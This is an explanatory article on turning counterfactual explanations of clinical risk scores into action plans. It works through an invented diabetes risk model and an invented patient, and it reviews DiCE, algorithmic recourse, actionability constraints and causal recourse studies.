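# From counterfactual explanations to clinical action plans for patients at risk

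## What a counterfactual explanation of a risk score says

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's measurements to estimate the probability of an illness or event within a set number of years. Doctors use these models to decide whom to examine further and whom to treat. A counterfactual explanation is the smallest change to the patient's measurements that would have given a different prediction. For example, the model would have placed a woman in the low-risk group instead of the high-risk group if her blood pressure had been 121 rather than 148.

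Machine learning researchers developed the method in the late 2010s, mostly for loans and similar decisions, to explain the output of models too complicated to interpret directly. Health researchers then adopted it, and some now present the changes it identifies as actions for a patient to take. Turning a change that alters a prediction into advice also requires knowing what the patient can change, what causes her risk, what guidelines recommend for someone like her, and how quickly she can safely make the change.

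### A risk model, its threshold and its horizon

The example here is an invented 62-year-old woman who weighs 90 kg and has a body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) of 33. Her HbA1c, the share of haemoglobin carrying glucose, is 6.3%; it reflects average blood sugar over about three months. Her systolic blood pressure, the higher of the two numbers in a reading, is 148 mmHg, and her HDL cholesterol is 40 mg/dL. She has sore knees and has fallen once.

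The model that scores her is invented too. Its coefficients come from no study and nobody should apply them to a real person. It estimates her risk of developing diabetes within five years:

$$z = -2.2 + 1.5(\text{HbA1c} - 6.0) + 0.08(\text{BMI} - 30) + 0.02(\text{systolic} - 130) - 0.03(\text{HDL} - 50)$$

$$\text{risk} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

Her HbA1c adds 0.45 to the starting value of −2.2, her BMI adds 0.24, her blood pressure 0.36 and her low HDL 0.30. That makes z = −0.85, which the second line converts to a risk of 30%. The formula has no term for her age, her knees or her fall, so a search over its inputs can't take them into account.

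To turn a probability into a label, somebody has to choose a decision threshold, the predicted risk above which the model labels a patient high risk. Here it is 20%. The choice is a trade-off between missed cases and needless follow-up, and it also determines how large a change every counterfactual explanation requires. A risk of 20% corresponds to z = ln(0.20/0.80) = −1.386, so the patient's z has to fall by 0.536. With a threshold of 25%, the same patient's z would have to fall by only 0.249, and her systolic pressure would have to fall to 135 rather than 121.

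The prediction's time horizon is five years from the day of measurement, and the model uses only the input values from that day. A counterfactual explanation therefore describes a woman whose pressure is already 121 today, not one who reaches 121 next spring. Some models predict the time until an event instead of the chance of it within a fixed period. For these, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* describes a method by Kovalev and colleagues that looks for the nearest altered patient whose expected time to the event is longer by a margin r, which the modeller has to set by hand. This method also leaves out how long the change itself would take.

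### Finding the smallest change

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed the method for people subject to automated decisions, with European data protection law in mind. They wanted an explanation to help a person understand a decision, contest it, or learn what could change the result in future. A counterfactual explanation describes only how the output depends on the inputs, so a lay reader does not need to understand the inner workings of a neural network. Their explanations have a fixed form: the score came out as it did because certain variables had certain values; if those variables had taken other values and all others had stayed the same, the score would have been different.

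Counterfactual explanations draw on the philosophy of knowledge, where one test of a belief is whether the believer would drop it if the facts were different. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who believes a woman is trustworthy because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, I would not trust her" correctly describes the belief but does not help anyone decide whom to trust. Similarly, a counterfactual explanation can correctly describe a risk model even when the model is wrong about the patient.

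To find the smallest change, they solve an optimisation problem:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

Here x is the patient's actual set of measurements, x′ the altered set, f the model, y′ the target prediction, and d a measure of the distance between the two sets. The squared term penalises a prediction that misses the target, with λ setting how heavily a miss counts, and d penalises a large change. In practice the algorithm solves for x′, raises λ, and solves again until the prediction is close enough to the target. Many later papers, including *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Should be Human-Centered and Temporally Coherent* (Chukwu, Schouten and colleagues, 2025), instead write the formula as prediction loss plus λ times distance. The trade-off is the same, but raising λ then keeps x′ closer to x, at the risk that the prediction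 never reaches the target.

The squared term flattens out at the target while the distance does not, so for any finite λ the best x′ stops slightly short of the target. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network on eight variables to predict diabetes in women of Pima heritage, and asked what would have to differ for a woman to score 0.5. The three answers they print, such as "if your 2-hour serum insulin level was 154.3", all end at a score of 0.51. A clinic with a 20% threshold would therefore have to set its target a little below 20%.

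What counts as "smallest" depends on the ruler. Wachter and colleagues add up the absolute changes, each divided by the median absolute deviation (MAD) of that variable, which is the typical gap between a person's value and the median:

$$d(x, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

Dividing by the MAD makes millimetres of mercury comparable with percentage points of HbA1c. Absolute differences also tend to concentrate the change in a few variables, whereas squared differences spread it thinly over all of them. For a model of law students' grades, a search using unweighted squared distance, with race held to its two recorded values, gave counterfactuals with earlier grade averages of −1.6 and 8.4, which no student has. With the MAD-weighted distance, the search left the grade average unchanged and altered the entrance exam score. For black students it also changed race, which exposed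 a bias in the model.

For the example patient, suppose the MADs are 0.3 points of HbA1c, 4 units of BMI, 12 mmHg and 10 mg/dL of HDL (invented, like the model). Five changes that bring her below 20% are these:

| Change | New z | Predicted risk | Inputs changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDL from 40 to 58 mg/dL | −1.39 | 19.9% | 1 | 1.80 |
| Systolic pressure from 148 to 121 mmHg | −1.39 | 19.9% | 1 | 2.25 |
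| BMI from 33 to 26.2 (90 kg to about 71 kg) | −1.39 | 19.9% | 1 | 1.70 |
| HbA1c from 6.3% to 5.94% | −1.39 | 19.9% | 1 | 1.20 |
| BMI to 30.7 (about 84 kg), HbA1c to 6.15% and systolic pressure to 138 mmHg | −1.46 | 18.9% | 3 | 1.91 |

All five are valid, which means that each moves the model's prediction across the decision threshold. The word means nothing more than that.

By this measure the HbA1c change is the smallest, so it is the counterfactual explanation in the strict sense. When a score is a sum of terms, no combination of changes is smaller than changing only the input with the largest product of coefficient and MAD. That product is 0.45 for HbA1c, 0.32 for BMI, 0.30 for HDL and 0.24 for blood pressure. But the ranking depends on how much values vary in the population that supplied the data. If the MAD of BMI were 6 instead of 4, the smallest change would be a weight loss of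 18.5 kg.

The smallest change that gets a patient across a threshold is also fragile, because it leaves her only just past it. If the patient's blood pressure fell to 122 instead of 121, her predicted risk would be 20.3% and she would still be labelled high risk. Few people would trust a blood pressure reading to be accurate to 1 mmHg. Chukwu and colleagues tested four methods for generating counterfactuals on four time-series data sets, two of which were heart or brain signals, and found that the counterfactuals were highly sensitive to random noise added to them.

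### Several alternatives at once

Wachter and colleagues already thought that several different counterfactuals would often help more than the single closest one, because the closest may turn on something the person cannot alter. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2019), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, built that thought into the search. Their software, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), became the common tool. The user asks for k alternatives $c_1, \dots, c_k$ together, and the program minimises

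$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{yloss}(f(c_i), y) + \frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d(c_i, x) - \lambda_2 \det K, \qquad K_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + d(c_i, c_j)}$$

The first two terms are the same as before, averaged over the alternatives, except that $\lambda_1$ now weights the distance. The last term is new, and its minus sign means that minimizing the loss favors alternatives that differ from each other. With two alternatives, the determinant of K is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², where d is the distance between them. It is zero when they are identical, 0.75 when they are one unit apart, and close to 1 when they are far apart. Mothilal and colleagues also replaced the squared loss with a hinge loss, which falls to zero once the prediction is safely past the threshold. A squared loss with a target of 0 or 1 would continue to favor bigger changes long after the label had switched.

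They score a set of alternatives on four properties:

- Validity is the share of the alternatives requested that come back distinct and cross the threshold.
- Proximity is how close the alternatives lie to the original, on average.
- Sparsity is how few inputs they alter. DiCE deals with this after the search, moving small changes back towards the original values for as long as the prediction holds.
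- Diversity is how far the alternatives lie from one another.

The patient's five changes do well on validity and, apart from the combined one, on sparsity. The set is also diverse, because four of the changes each alter a different input, but this diversity reduces proximity. A program that optimised only for proximity would return five small variations on the HbA1c change. Mothilal and colleagues point out that no method can maximise both proximity and diversity.

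Their own tests support this. On data about income, loans, credit risk and bail, with 500 people drawn from each test set, DiCE returned nearly 100% valid alternatives however many they requested, while simpler methods produced more duplicates and failures as the number rose. On one loan data set, its alternatives were up to eleven times as diverse as those of the rival methods, but also further from the original. The tests compared algorithms. No applicant or patient judged the output, and none of the four data sets is medical. One suggestion for a higher income was to get married, because marriage and income are correlated in the census data and the search could not tell correlation from cause.

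DiCE's default settings can mislead clinical users in particular. Its introductory guide treats any output of 0.5 or more as the positive class, and by default the software looks for changes that move a person into the opposite class. The example patient's risk is 30%, which puts her in the negative class, so the program would look for changes that push her risk above 50%. The user has to build in the 20% threshold first, for instance by adding 1.386 to z so that a risk of 20% comes out as 50%.

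DiCE is still widely used. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) lists it among the explanation methods suited to health care. *Counterfactual Modeling With Fine-Tuned LLMs for Health Intervention Design* proposes generating counterfactuals with large language models instead, partly because search methods like DiCE have difficulty producing clinically plausible changes.

### Explanation and recommendation

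So far we have covered why a patient received a particular score, but she is more likely to ask what she should do. Algorithmic recourse is the study of what a person can do to obtain a better decision or prediction from a model. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (Karimi, Barthe and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes explanations, which describe the profile that would have led to the better result, from recommendations, which describe the actions that would have led the person to that profile. An explanation requires only the model, because one can change the inputs and observe the output. A recommendation requires knowing how the inputs affect one another in the world, because a person who acts on one will usually change others too. The survey covers more than fifty technical papers, the vast majority of which offer only explanations.

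It is easy to mistake a counterfactual explanation for advice, since the same numbers appear in both. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write that a counterfactual explanation informs people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". They trace the mistake to a chain of unstated assumptions, which for the example patient would start from a fact about the model's formula: "Had your pressure been 121 at today's visit, the model would have given 19.9%". "If your pressure is 121 next year, the model will give 19.9%" also assumes that the clinic keeps the same model and that her other measurements stay the same. "Get your pressure down to 121" assumes much more, including that someone has named a way to do it. Blood pressure and HbA1c are biomarkers, measured quantities that reflect bodily processes. An action is something that a patient or clinician does,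 such as walking more or starting a drug, and the table of five changes contains no actions.

None of this makes counterfactuals worse as explanations. Wachter and colleagues wanted them partly as a way to check the data, which requires only a valid change. If a clerk had typed 40 for an HDL of 58, the first row of the table would show that this entry alone determines the patient's label. They argue that lay people can use counterfactuals without a causal model, but accept that counterfactuals drawn from an accurate causal model may be useful to experts. Their example is a medical professional choosing an intervention to move a patient out of an at-risk group.

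Recent medical papers vary in how carefully they observe that distinction. Nahar, Siam and colleagues (2026), in *Stacked Ensemble Model With Explainable AI for Early Detection of Heart Disease*, ran DiCE on a patient their model had labelled high risk, and all three alternatives it generated changed the patient's sex. They say this change is not actionable and suggest using such output to audit the model.

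In *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification*, Alalawi (2026) held age and sex fixed but still got a valid counterfactual that a hepatologist would not want. It changed a patient's predicted label from cirrhosis to the milder hepatitis by raising AST and GGT, two liver enzymes that typically fall as the liver recovers. Alalawi interprets this as movement towards the model's decision boundary and states that the outputs are not treatment recommendations.

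By contrast, *LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways*, a 2025 study of high blood sugar, counts its perfect validity score of 1.000 as one of the signs of "strong potential for clinical validity". The score means only that all its counterfactuals crossed the threshold, which has almost nothing to do with clinical validity. Alalawi's counterfactual with rising liver enzymes would also count as valid by this measure.

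A change can become advice with dates only if five premises are true of this patient. Running the model shows whether the first is true, but the other four need evidence from other sources.

1. The prediction would change. All five changes in the table pass, by arithmetic.
2. The patient can make the change. A change that she could bring about, given what is open to alteration and at what effort, is feasible. Sore knees bear on this directly if the way to a lower BMI is more walking.
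3. Making the change lowers her real risk. A model of this kind learns by comparing different people. Those with an HDL of 58 may develop diabetes less often than those with 40, and it may still do nothing for this woman to raise hers.
4. The change suits this patient under clinical guidelines. A feasible change that a competent clinician, using current guidelines, would advise for her is clinically appropriate. Driving systolic pressure down to 121 with drugs is a different proposition for someone who has already had a fall.
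5. She can make the change safely in the time set. Losing 18.5 kg over two years and losing it over three months lead to the same row of the table and the same 19.9%, but a doctor would not treat them as the same plan.

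## Which changes a patient can make

A program that searches for counterfactuals can alter any input that nobody has ruled out. In one case, a search on a heart disease model produced the suggestion that a patient change sex. Someone therefore has to go through the model's inputs and decide what, if anything, could alter each one before asking whether a patient could make the change.

### Four kinds of input

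Researchers on algorithmic recourse usually sort inputs into immutable, conditionally mutable and mutable, as *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021) does. Medicine needs a fourth group, because "mutable" covers both taking a blood pressure pill, which a patient can do directly, and the blood pressure reading, which a patient can change only indirectly.

- Fixed inputs, such as age, sex and family history. Nothing that a patient or doctor does will alter them.
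- Slow or partly changeable inputs. A smoker can become an ex-smoker but can never become someone who has not smoked. A diagnosis of hypertension usually stays in the record even when treatment has brought the pressure down.
- Biomarkers, such as blood pressure, HbA1c and cholesterol. These do change, but only because something else has changed first. Weight belongs here too, although people speak of losing it as if that were one act.
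- Actions, such as minutes walked per week or the dose of a drug.

All four inputs of the example patient's model are biomarkers, but some models also include actions among their inputs. *Acute myocardial infarction prognosis prediction with reliable and interpretable artificial intelligence system* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) uses a Korean registry of heart attack patients that lists the drugs each patient went home with. The user must first select inputs that clinicians can influence, such as a medication, and set limits on them, such as the dose. The system then generates counterfactuals with DiCE. If a counterfactual changes a medication, a clinician can prescribe that change, but the drug may not have the effect the model predicts.

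Diagnoses are the easiest inputs to misclassify as changeable. In *A Hybrid Enumeration Framework for Optimal Counterfactual Generation*, Cheng, Azhir and colleagues (2025) predicted which patients with heart failure would need hospital care for it after COVID-19. Their program tries every combination of flipped yes/no inputs, up to 65,535 of them, and keeps the best. It can hold chosen inputs fixed, but the diagnoses were open to change in the published examples. For an 83-year-old woman with poorly controlled hypertension, the counterfactual "no HTN" (no hypertension) cut the predicted risk from 74% to 8%. For a 54-year-old man whose diabetes had damaged his eyes, kidneys and nerves, "no diabetes" cut it from 72% to 15%. Cheng and colleagues present these changes as actionable, but neither patient can become a person who never had the disease. The woman's doctor could treat her blood pressure,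 but the 8% is not an estimate of her risk after treatment.

### Locks, ranges and costs

Work on these restrictions began with credit scoring. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, asked whether a person whom a bank had turned down could do anything to get the loan. They wrote the search as

$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = +1, \quad a \in A(x)$$

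where x is the person's inputs, a the change to them, f the model, +1 the decision the person wants, and A(x) the set of changes open to someone with those inputs. For a locked input, the only permitted change is zero. For "has a doctorate", the permitted change runs from no to yes and never back. The number of credit cards has to stay a whole number.

They divide each changeable input into a grid of possible values and pass the problem to an integer-programming solver, a standard tool for optimising over discrete choices. In their experiments, the solver took under a tenth of a second to return either the easiest permitted change or a proof that there is none. The proof was the main advance, because when an unrestricted search returns a lower age, the result doesn't show whether the patient could have made some other change.

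The example patient's model is linear before the final conversion to a probability, so the same method works for her. Suppose she and her doctor agree on limits for what she could reach in a year. Like the model, these limits are invented, and they are not based on any guideline.

| Input | Today | Furthest she could get | Largest fall in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | 33 | 31.2 (about 5 kg lighter) | 0.144 |
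| Systolic pressure | 148 mmHg | 140 mmHg | 0.160 |
| HDL | 40 mg/dL | 43 mg/dL | 0.090 |
| HbA1c | 6.3% | 6.15% | 0.225 |

Her z has to fall by 0.536 to bring her predicted risk below the 20% threshold. All four changes together lower it by 0.619, which gives a predicted risk of 18.7%. If she leaves out any one of them, her risk stays above the threshold. None of the five counterfactuals in the earlier table is feasible, including the combined one, which required a BMI of 30.7 and a systolic pressure of 138.

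If she lost no weight, the other three changes at their limits would lower her risk only to 21.0%, and the solver would correctly find that no permitted change is enough. With a threshold of 25%, two of the four changes would suffice. Ustun and colleagues warn that people may be able to change a model's decision at one threshold but not at a stricter one.

However, the proof is only as reliable as the limits. Ustun and colleagues advise setting loose limits, so that an overly cautious guess does not lead to the false conclusion that a person cannot change their prediction. They rely on the cost function to expose drastic demands, such as raising an income from $50,000 to $1 million. It measures how many percentiles a person would have to move within the population. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) includes a version in which moving from the 90th percentile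 to the 95th has a higher cost than moving from the 50th to the 55th.

Population ranks are a poor guide to how much effort a change takes one patient. *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* starts from the fact that this effort differs between people and is unknown. If sore knees made weight loss twice as hard for the example patient, the BMI-only change would go from the second easiest of her five options to the hardest. But nobody has measured whether it is twice as hard for her, and a higher effort estimate only makes a change less likely to be chosen, whereas locking a feature rules the change out. A search can still return the 18.5 kg weight loss if every other option is rated harder. Some later methods estimate effort from a person's own habits instead.

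Another approach changes the model itself. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) trains a classifier on counterfactuals while protecting the inputs that people cannot change, and gives a proof for linear models that this makes the classifier less sensitive to the protected inputs relative to the others. That would suit a lender, but in medicine age is often among the best predictors, and a model that gives it less weight may predict worse.

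### Staying close to real patients

Locks and ranges mostly restrict inputs one at a time, so a set of values can satisfy them all and still not describe a realistic person. A further restriction, plausibility, is that the altered record should resemble records of real people. The simplest way to ensure this is to return a real person's record. When Cheng and colleagues' program has too many combinations to enumerate, it searches the data for the nearest patients who have the desired prediction and match the original patient on every fixed input.

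*FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) instead generates new records with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each record into a short code and rebuilds a record from that code. The network rebuilds only the changeable attributes, aiming for the desired prediction, and the program then copies the fixed ones, such as race, from the original record.

Training penalises it for moving far from the original, missing the desired prediction and changing many attributes. Training also penalises it for breaking rules written by an expert, and for breaking links between attributes that a separate algorithm has inferred from the data. A last penalty uses the local outlier factor, which compares the density of points around a record with the density around its neighbours. A value near 1 means the record sits among others like it, and a much larger value means it is an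 outlier.

Markou and colleagues tested FCx on two census data sets about income, a newer equivalent, and law school records, none of which is medical. Every counterfactual reached the desired prediction. Their "feasibility score" is the share of counterfactuals that satisfy a rule. On the income data, the rule was either that age must not fall or that a higher level of education must come with a higher age.

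By the first rule, FCx scored 75% on the best-known of these data sets, against 12% for DiCE, and between 91% and 94% on the other three. About one in four of its suggestions on the best-known set therefore still made the person younger. Markou and colleagues describe the method as guaranteeing feasibility, but a penalty during training only makes violations rarer. Locking age, as DiCE allows, would have prevented these violations entirely. Their definition of "feasible" is also too weak for patients, because a record can obey the rules and resemble real ones but still be out of a particular patient's reach.

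### The first diabetes study

*A novel method to derive personalized minimum viable recommendations* (Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues, 2022), from Italy and Canada, was an early medical attempt to combine locked inputs with closeness to real patients. It used Canadian primary care records of 2,791 people who went on to develop type 2 diabetes and 2,791 who did not. Each person's readings were averaged over the period from six years to one year before diagnosis, or before the last visit for those without one. The ten inputs were age, sex, hypertension diagnosis, fasting blood sugar, BMI, systolic pressure, HDL, LDL, triglycerides and total cholesterol.

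The classifier draws two regions, one around the high-risk patients and one around the low-risk patients, each as small as possible while containing most of its group. People who fall in neither region, or in both, get no label. To find a counterfactual, the program generates 10,000 candidate points in the low-risk region and picks the one nearest to the patient. It keeps age and sex fixed, along with any existing hypertension diagnosis, partly because the database records when the condition began but not when it ended. The program can add a hypertension diagnosis, so in principle a patient's lower-risk target could include developing the condition.

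The program found a counterfactual for 731 of 734 high-risk patients, an availability of 99.6%. All 731 were guaranteed to be valid because the search only picks points inside the low-risk region. The weakness was the region itself, which wrongly included 36% of the patients held back from training who later developed diabetes. A patient who reached a target just inside its edge could therefore still resemble people who developed the disease.

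So Lenatti and colleagues shrank the low-risk region until it held only 9% of the future diabetics in the held-back group. This "conservative" region contained only 750 of the 1,954 real low-risk patients in the training data. Validity stayed at 100%, but availability fell to 65%. More patients now lay outside the region, 1,361 in all, and the program found targets for 882 of them. It found none for the other 479, probably because no candidate point in the smaller region fitted their locked inputs.

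One patient was a 63-year-old woman with hypertension. Her fasting glucose was 6.2 mmol/L, above the study's prediabetes line of 5.6, and her systolic pressure was 133. The original region gave her targets of 5.3 mmol/L and 124, while the conservative region gave her 4.5 and 114. Its targets also included lowering her BMI from 28.7 to 25, a loss of 13% of her weight, and lowering her HDL from 1.1 to 0.8 mmol/L. The HDL target is in the wrong direction, because the paper puts the optimum for women above 1.3.

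Some BMI targets were also in the wrong direction. Among women without hypertension, the median change in BMI was +0.05, so about half of them received a target at or above their current BMI. For a quarter, the target was at least 3.08 units higher, which is 8 kg for someone of the example patient's height.

Lenatti and colleagues do not explain this, but it follows from their search procedure, which looks for the nearest point and treats a rise in BMI the same as an equally large fall. The candidates are also thinly spread. A regular grid of 10,000 points over ten inputs would have only two or three values for each input, so the nearest candidate will usually differ from the patient on almost every input, in either direction. A rule against raising BMI above its current value would have prevented this for women who were already overweight.

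They also surveyed seven Canadian clinicians: two in primary care and one each in endocrinology, surgery, health informatics, emergency medicine and dermatology. All seven agreed with the targets for the 63-year-old woman, including the drop in HDL. The clinicians were divided over a 55-year-old man whose target was to lower his BMI from 44.1 to 40. Three moderately disagreed, and the objection was that such a small reduction would not lower his risk.

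Lenatti and colleagues reply that the reduction is still 9% of his BMI and that the method is meant to find the smallest change worth making in a fairly short time. However, the survey did not include the period the targets covered. This omission does not fully explain the disagreement, because counterfactuals are designed to be small, and the clinicians were judging whether the change would matter to his health.

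### The lung-disease follow-up

Lenatti, Carlevaro and colleagues followed up with more patients and stricter rules in *Estimation and Conformity Evaluation of Multi-Class Counterfactual Explanations for Chronic Disease Prevention* (2024). They studied 9,613 people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways usually caused by smoking. They used the Framingham score, an established formula, to sort these patients into low, moderate and high ten-year risk of heart and blood vessel disease. The classifier therefore learned to reproduce a score, and the study did not check which patients later had heart attacks.

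In Lenatti's doctoral thesis, *Counterfactual-based Recommendations for Prevention of High-Prevalence Chronic Diseases* (2026), age, sex, hypertension and diabetes could not change. Smoking could change only from "yes" to "ex". Each biomarker had a maximum, such as 140 mmHg for systolic pressure and 35 for BMI, but no minimum.

Because age and sex were locked, only changes in blood pressure, weight and blood tests could lower a patient's risk. The median age was 56 in the low-risk group and 73 in the high-risk group, and 76% of the low-risk patients were women, compared with 15% of the high-risk ones. To reach low risk, a typical high-risk patient therefore had to make up for being 17 years older, and usually for being a man. The group's own search method found a route from high to moderate risk for every patient, but a route to low risk for only 69%. DiCE found both routes for about 98%,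 with smaller changes.

Because some results were absurd, the researchers added a filter. It scores each counterfactual by its distance from the patient and from the average patient in the target group, and discards those with the worst scores. One discarded counterfactual would have lowered the systolic pressure of a man in his early sixties from 138 to 97 and raised his BMI from 32.1 to 37.7, above the study's maximum.

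The thesis includes another counterfactual that the filter kept. It lowers a man's systolic pressure from 150 to 124 and his fasting glucose from 8.0 to 6.9 mmol/L. These changes seem reasonable, but it also sets his LDL at 4.5, his HDL at 2.0 and his total cholesterol at 3.2. This combination is impossible because total cholesterol includes the other two and so must be at least 6.5, although each value lies within its permitted range. A rule linking the three inputs, like the rule in FCx that ties education to age, would have excluded it. No clinicians judged the results, and the 2024 paper calls for expert assessment.

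A later chapter of the thesis tests the effect of the restrictions on 56 people who a model predicted would go from prediabetes to diabetes. It looks for changes that would return them to normal blood sugar. With no restrictions, DiCE altered age in 11% to 14% of cases, depending on the search method, and locking age prevented this.

Clinical ranges then ruled out extreme HDL values, which shifted the search towards other changes. With one search method, the average rise in HDL shrank from 0.50 to 0.03 mmol/L while the average cut in BMI doubled, from 4.7 to 9.5 units. Across all the methods under clinical ranges, the average BMI cut was about 6 to 12 units, or 16 to 33 kg at the example patient's height. Every target lay within a range that Lenatti had set as clinically plausible, but a range for healthy values limits the value a patient ends up with and gives little indication of how large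 a change she can make.

### Money, time, pain and other people

Ustun and colleagues write the set of possible changes as A(x), which depends on the model's inputs, x. Two women with the same BMI, blood pressure, HDL and HbA1c therefore get the same set. One may live next to a swimming pool and have the money and free evenings to use it, while the other may look after a husband with dementia and be unable to leave the house after six. Risk models rarely include data that would distinguish them. The 2022 diabetes study had no data on exercise, diet, medication or income, and lists all of these among the things a fuller version would need.

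The thesis includes a simulation that does model actions, namely how often, how long and how hard a person exercises. For some simulated patients, both 30 minutes every day at 60% intensity and 90 minutes three times a week at 70% kept blood sugar below the diabetic range over five years. The second plan takes an hour more each week, which matters little to many people. A carer may manage half an hour a day but be unable to leave for 90 minutes. For someone with sore knees, intensity may matter more than session length or total time. The simulation does not account for these circumstances, or for differences in age, sex or diet. Lenatti names motivation and socio-economic obstacles as likely difficulties, and suggests involving physical therapists in designing the plans.

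The risk model doesn't need any of this as an input, since it concerns what she can do and a clinician can ask her about it. Her answers can then set the limits, as they did in the table above. It is harder to decide which obstacles are fixed and which can be removed. Her age can't change, but a free exercise class might help if she is short of money, and a few hours of respite care might help if she is short of time.

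If a clinic enters both as locks, its software will report that a poor patient has no feasible change when in fact nobody has offered her one. Lenatti and colleagues saw a related danger when some clinicians doubted that the targets could apply to patients with restricted mobility or a fixed diet. The researchers considered defining a group of patients for whom the tool is suitable, but noted that this could itself introduce bias and left the choice to the clinician and the patient.

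The example patient's closest counterfactual, which lowers HbA1c from 6.3% to 5.94% and changes nothing else, passes most of these tests. HbA1c can change, so it isn't locked. The counterfactual is plausible because women with a BMI of 33 and an HbA1c of 5.94% surely exist. Only the invented one-year limit of 6.15% rules out this counterfactual, and a more optimistic doctor might have set that limit lower.

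But it specifies no action that she could accept or refuse. She could eat differently, walk more, swim, or take metformin, a drug that lowers blood sugar, though Lenatti and colleagues point out that it does not suit people with liver or kidney disease or heart failure. These options differ in how much they strain her knees, how much they cost and how much time they take. Most would also change her weight or blood pressure, which the counterfactual leaves unchanged. Whether she can reach an HbA1c of 5.94% depends on which of them she could keep up and how much they would change it.

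## Whether changing the number changes the risk

If the example patient lowered her HbA1c to 5.94%, her predicted risk would fall below the threshold. Her actual risk might fall by less, or not at all, because the model learned by comparing different people, and no researcher lowered anyone's HbA1c to measure the effect.

### Seeing and doing

The model estimates P(Y | x′), the share of people with measurements x′ who later develop diabetes. The patient needs to know P(Y | do(a), x), the chance that someone who now has measurements x will develop it if she takes action a. The "do" notation, from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, marks an action someone takes rather than something they observe. The two probabilities are equal only if, once the patient reaches x′, she resembles, in everything else that affects diabetes, the people who had those measurements all along.

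A feature can predict a disease well even when changing that feature would not affect the disease. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) gives the example of a hospital that uses a model to predict which untested visitors have Covid. A visitor with a cough gets a high score. Cough drops would lower the score but not treat the infection, because the cough is an effect of the infection. The hospital could make the model rely less on symptoms, but the predictions would probably get worse.

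### Working out what else would change

A structural causal model has an equation for each variable that gives its value as a function of its direct causes. *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) uses Pearl's formal definition, which has four parts: the observed variables, background variables determined by factors outside the model, the equations, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The model's causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Unlike a regression formula, each equation has a direction. If weight appears in the equation for blood pressure, changing weight changes blood pressure, but changing blood pressure does not change weight.

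To represent an action, one replaces the equation for the variable acted on with the new value and leaves the other equations unchanged. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) compares this to an idealised experiment that changes one factor and follows the change along the causal paths.

For the example patient, assume that each BMI point lost lowers HbA1c by 0.065 percentage points and each kilogram lost lowers systolic pressure by 1 mmHg. These effects are invented but plausible. Her equations are then

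$$\text{HbA1c} = 0.065 \times \text{BMI} + U_1, \qquad \text{systolic} = 1 \times \text{weight} + U_2$$

where U₁ and U₂ stand for everything else that affects her HbA1c and blood pressure. Karimi and colleagues use a three-step calculation, also from Pearl, to work out what an action would do to one person:

1. Abduction finds her background values from today's measurements. U₁ is 6.3 − 0.065 × 33 = 4.155, and U₂ is 148 − 90 = 58.
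2. Action sets the new value. A 7% weight loss takes her from 90 kg to 83.7 kg, which is a BMI of 30.7.
3. Prediction runs the equations again with the same U₁ and U₂. Her HbA1c becomes 6.15% and her systolic pressure about 142.

| | Today | BMI changes, the rest held fixed | BMI changes, with its consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMI | 33 | 30.7 | 30.7 |
| HbA1c | 6.3% | 6.3% | 6.15% |
| Systolic pressure | 148 mmHg | 148 mmHg | 142 mmHg |
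| HDL | 40 mg/dL | 40 mg/dL | 40 mg/dL |
| z | −0.85 | −1.03 | −1.39 |
| Predicted risk | 30% | 26% | 20% |

About two thirds of the fall in z comes from the knock-on effects, which an ordinary counterfactual search leaves out. She would have to lose 18.5 kg to get below the threshold if the other inputs were held fixed, but only about 6.3 kg when the knock-on effects are included. That is still more than the 5 kg she and her doctor thought she could lose in a year, which would leave her risk at 22%.

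Karimi and colleagues make the same point with a loan applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank. The lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their balance reaches $225,000. The nearest counterfactual is $5,000 more in the bank. But if people looking for a home save 30% of their salary, a $10,000 raise also adds $3,000 in savings. Together these qualify the applicant for the loan, with about half the effort by the paper's measure.

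Knock-on effects can also cancel the intended change in a prediction. Moving a rice paddy uphill cools it, so following a counterfactual that raises the altitude but holds the temperature constant may leave the predicted yield unchanged. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a counterfactual explanation is guaranteed to produce the profile it describes only if the inputs changed do not affect any others.

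They therefore search for the set of interventions that takes the least effort and whose consequences change the prediction, rather than for the nearest profile. For 50 people whom a credit model had labelled risky, actions taken directly from counterfactual explanations required on average 39% more effort than theirs with one type of model and 65% more with another. The comparison assumes that their causal equations, which they fitted to the same kind of credit records by linear regression, are correct.

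The idea of setting a variable to a value also fits medicine poorly. Karimi and colleagues note that injected insulin adds to the body's own regulation and cannot switch it off. They suggest modelling such treatments as additions to the value the equation already gives. Lowering HbA1c with a drug is this kind of intervention.

### A better score or a better outcome

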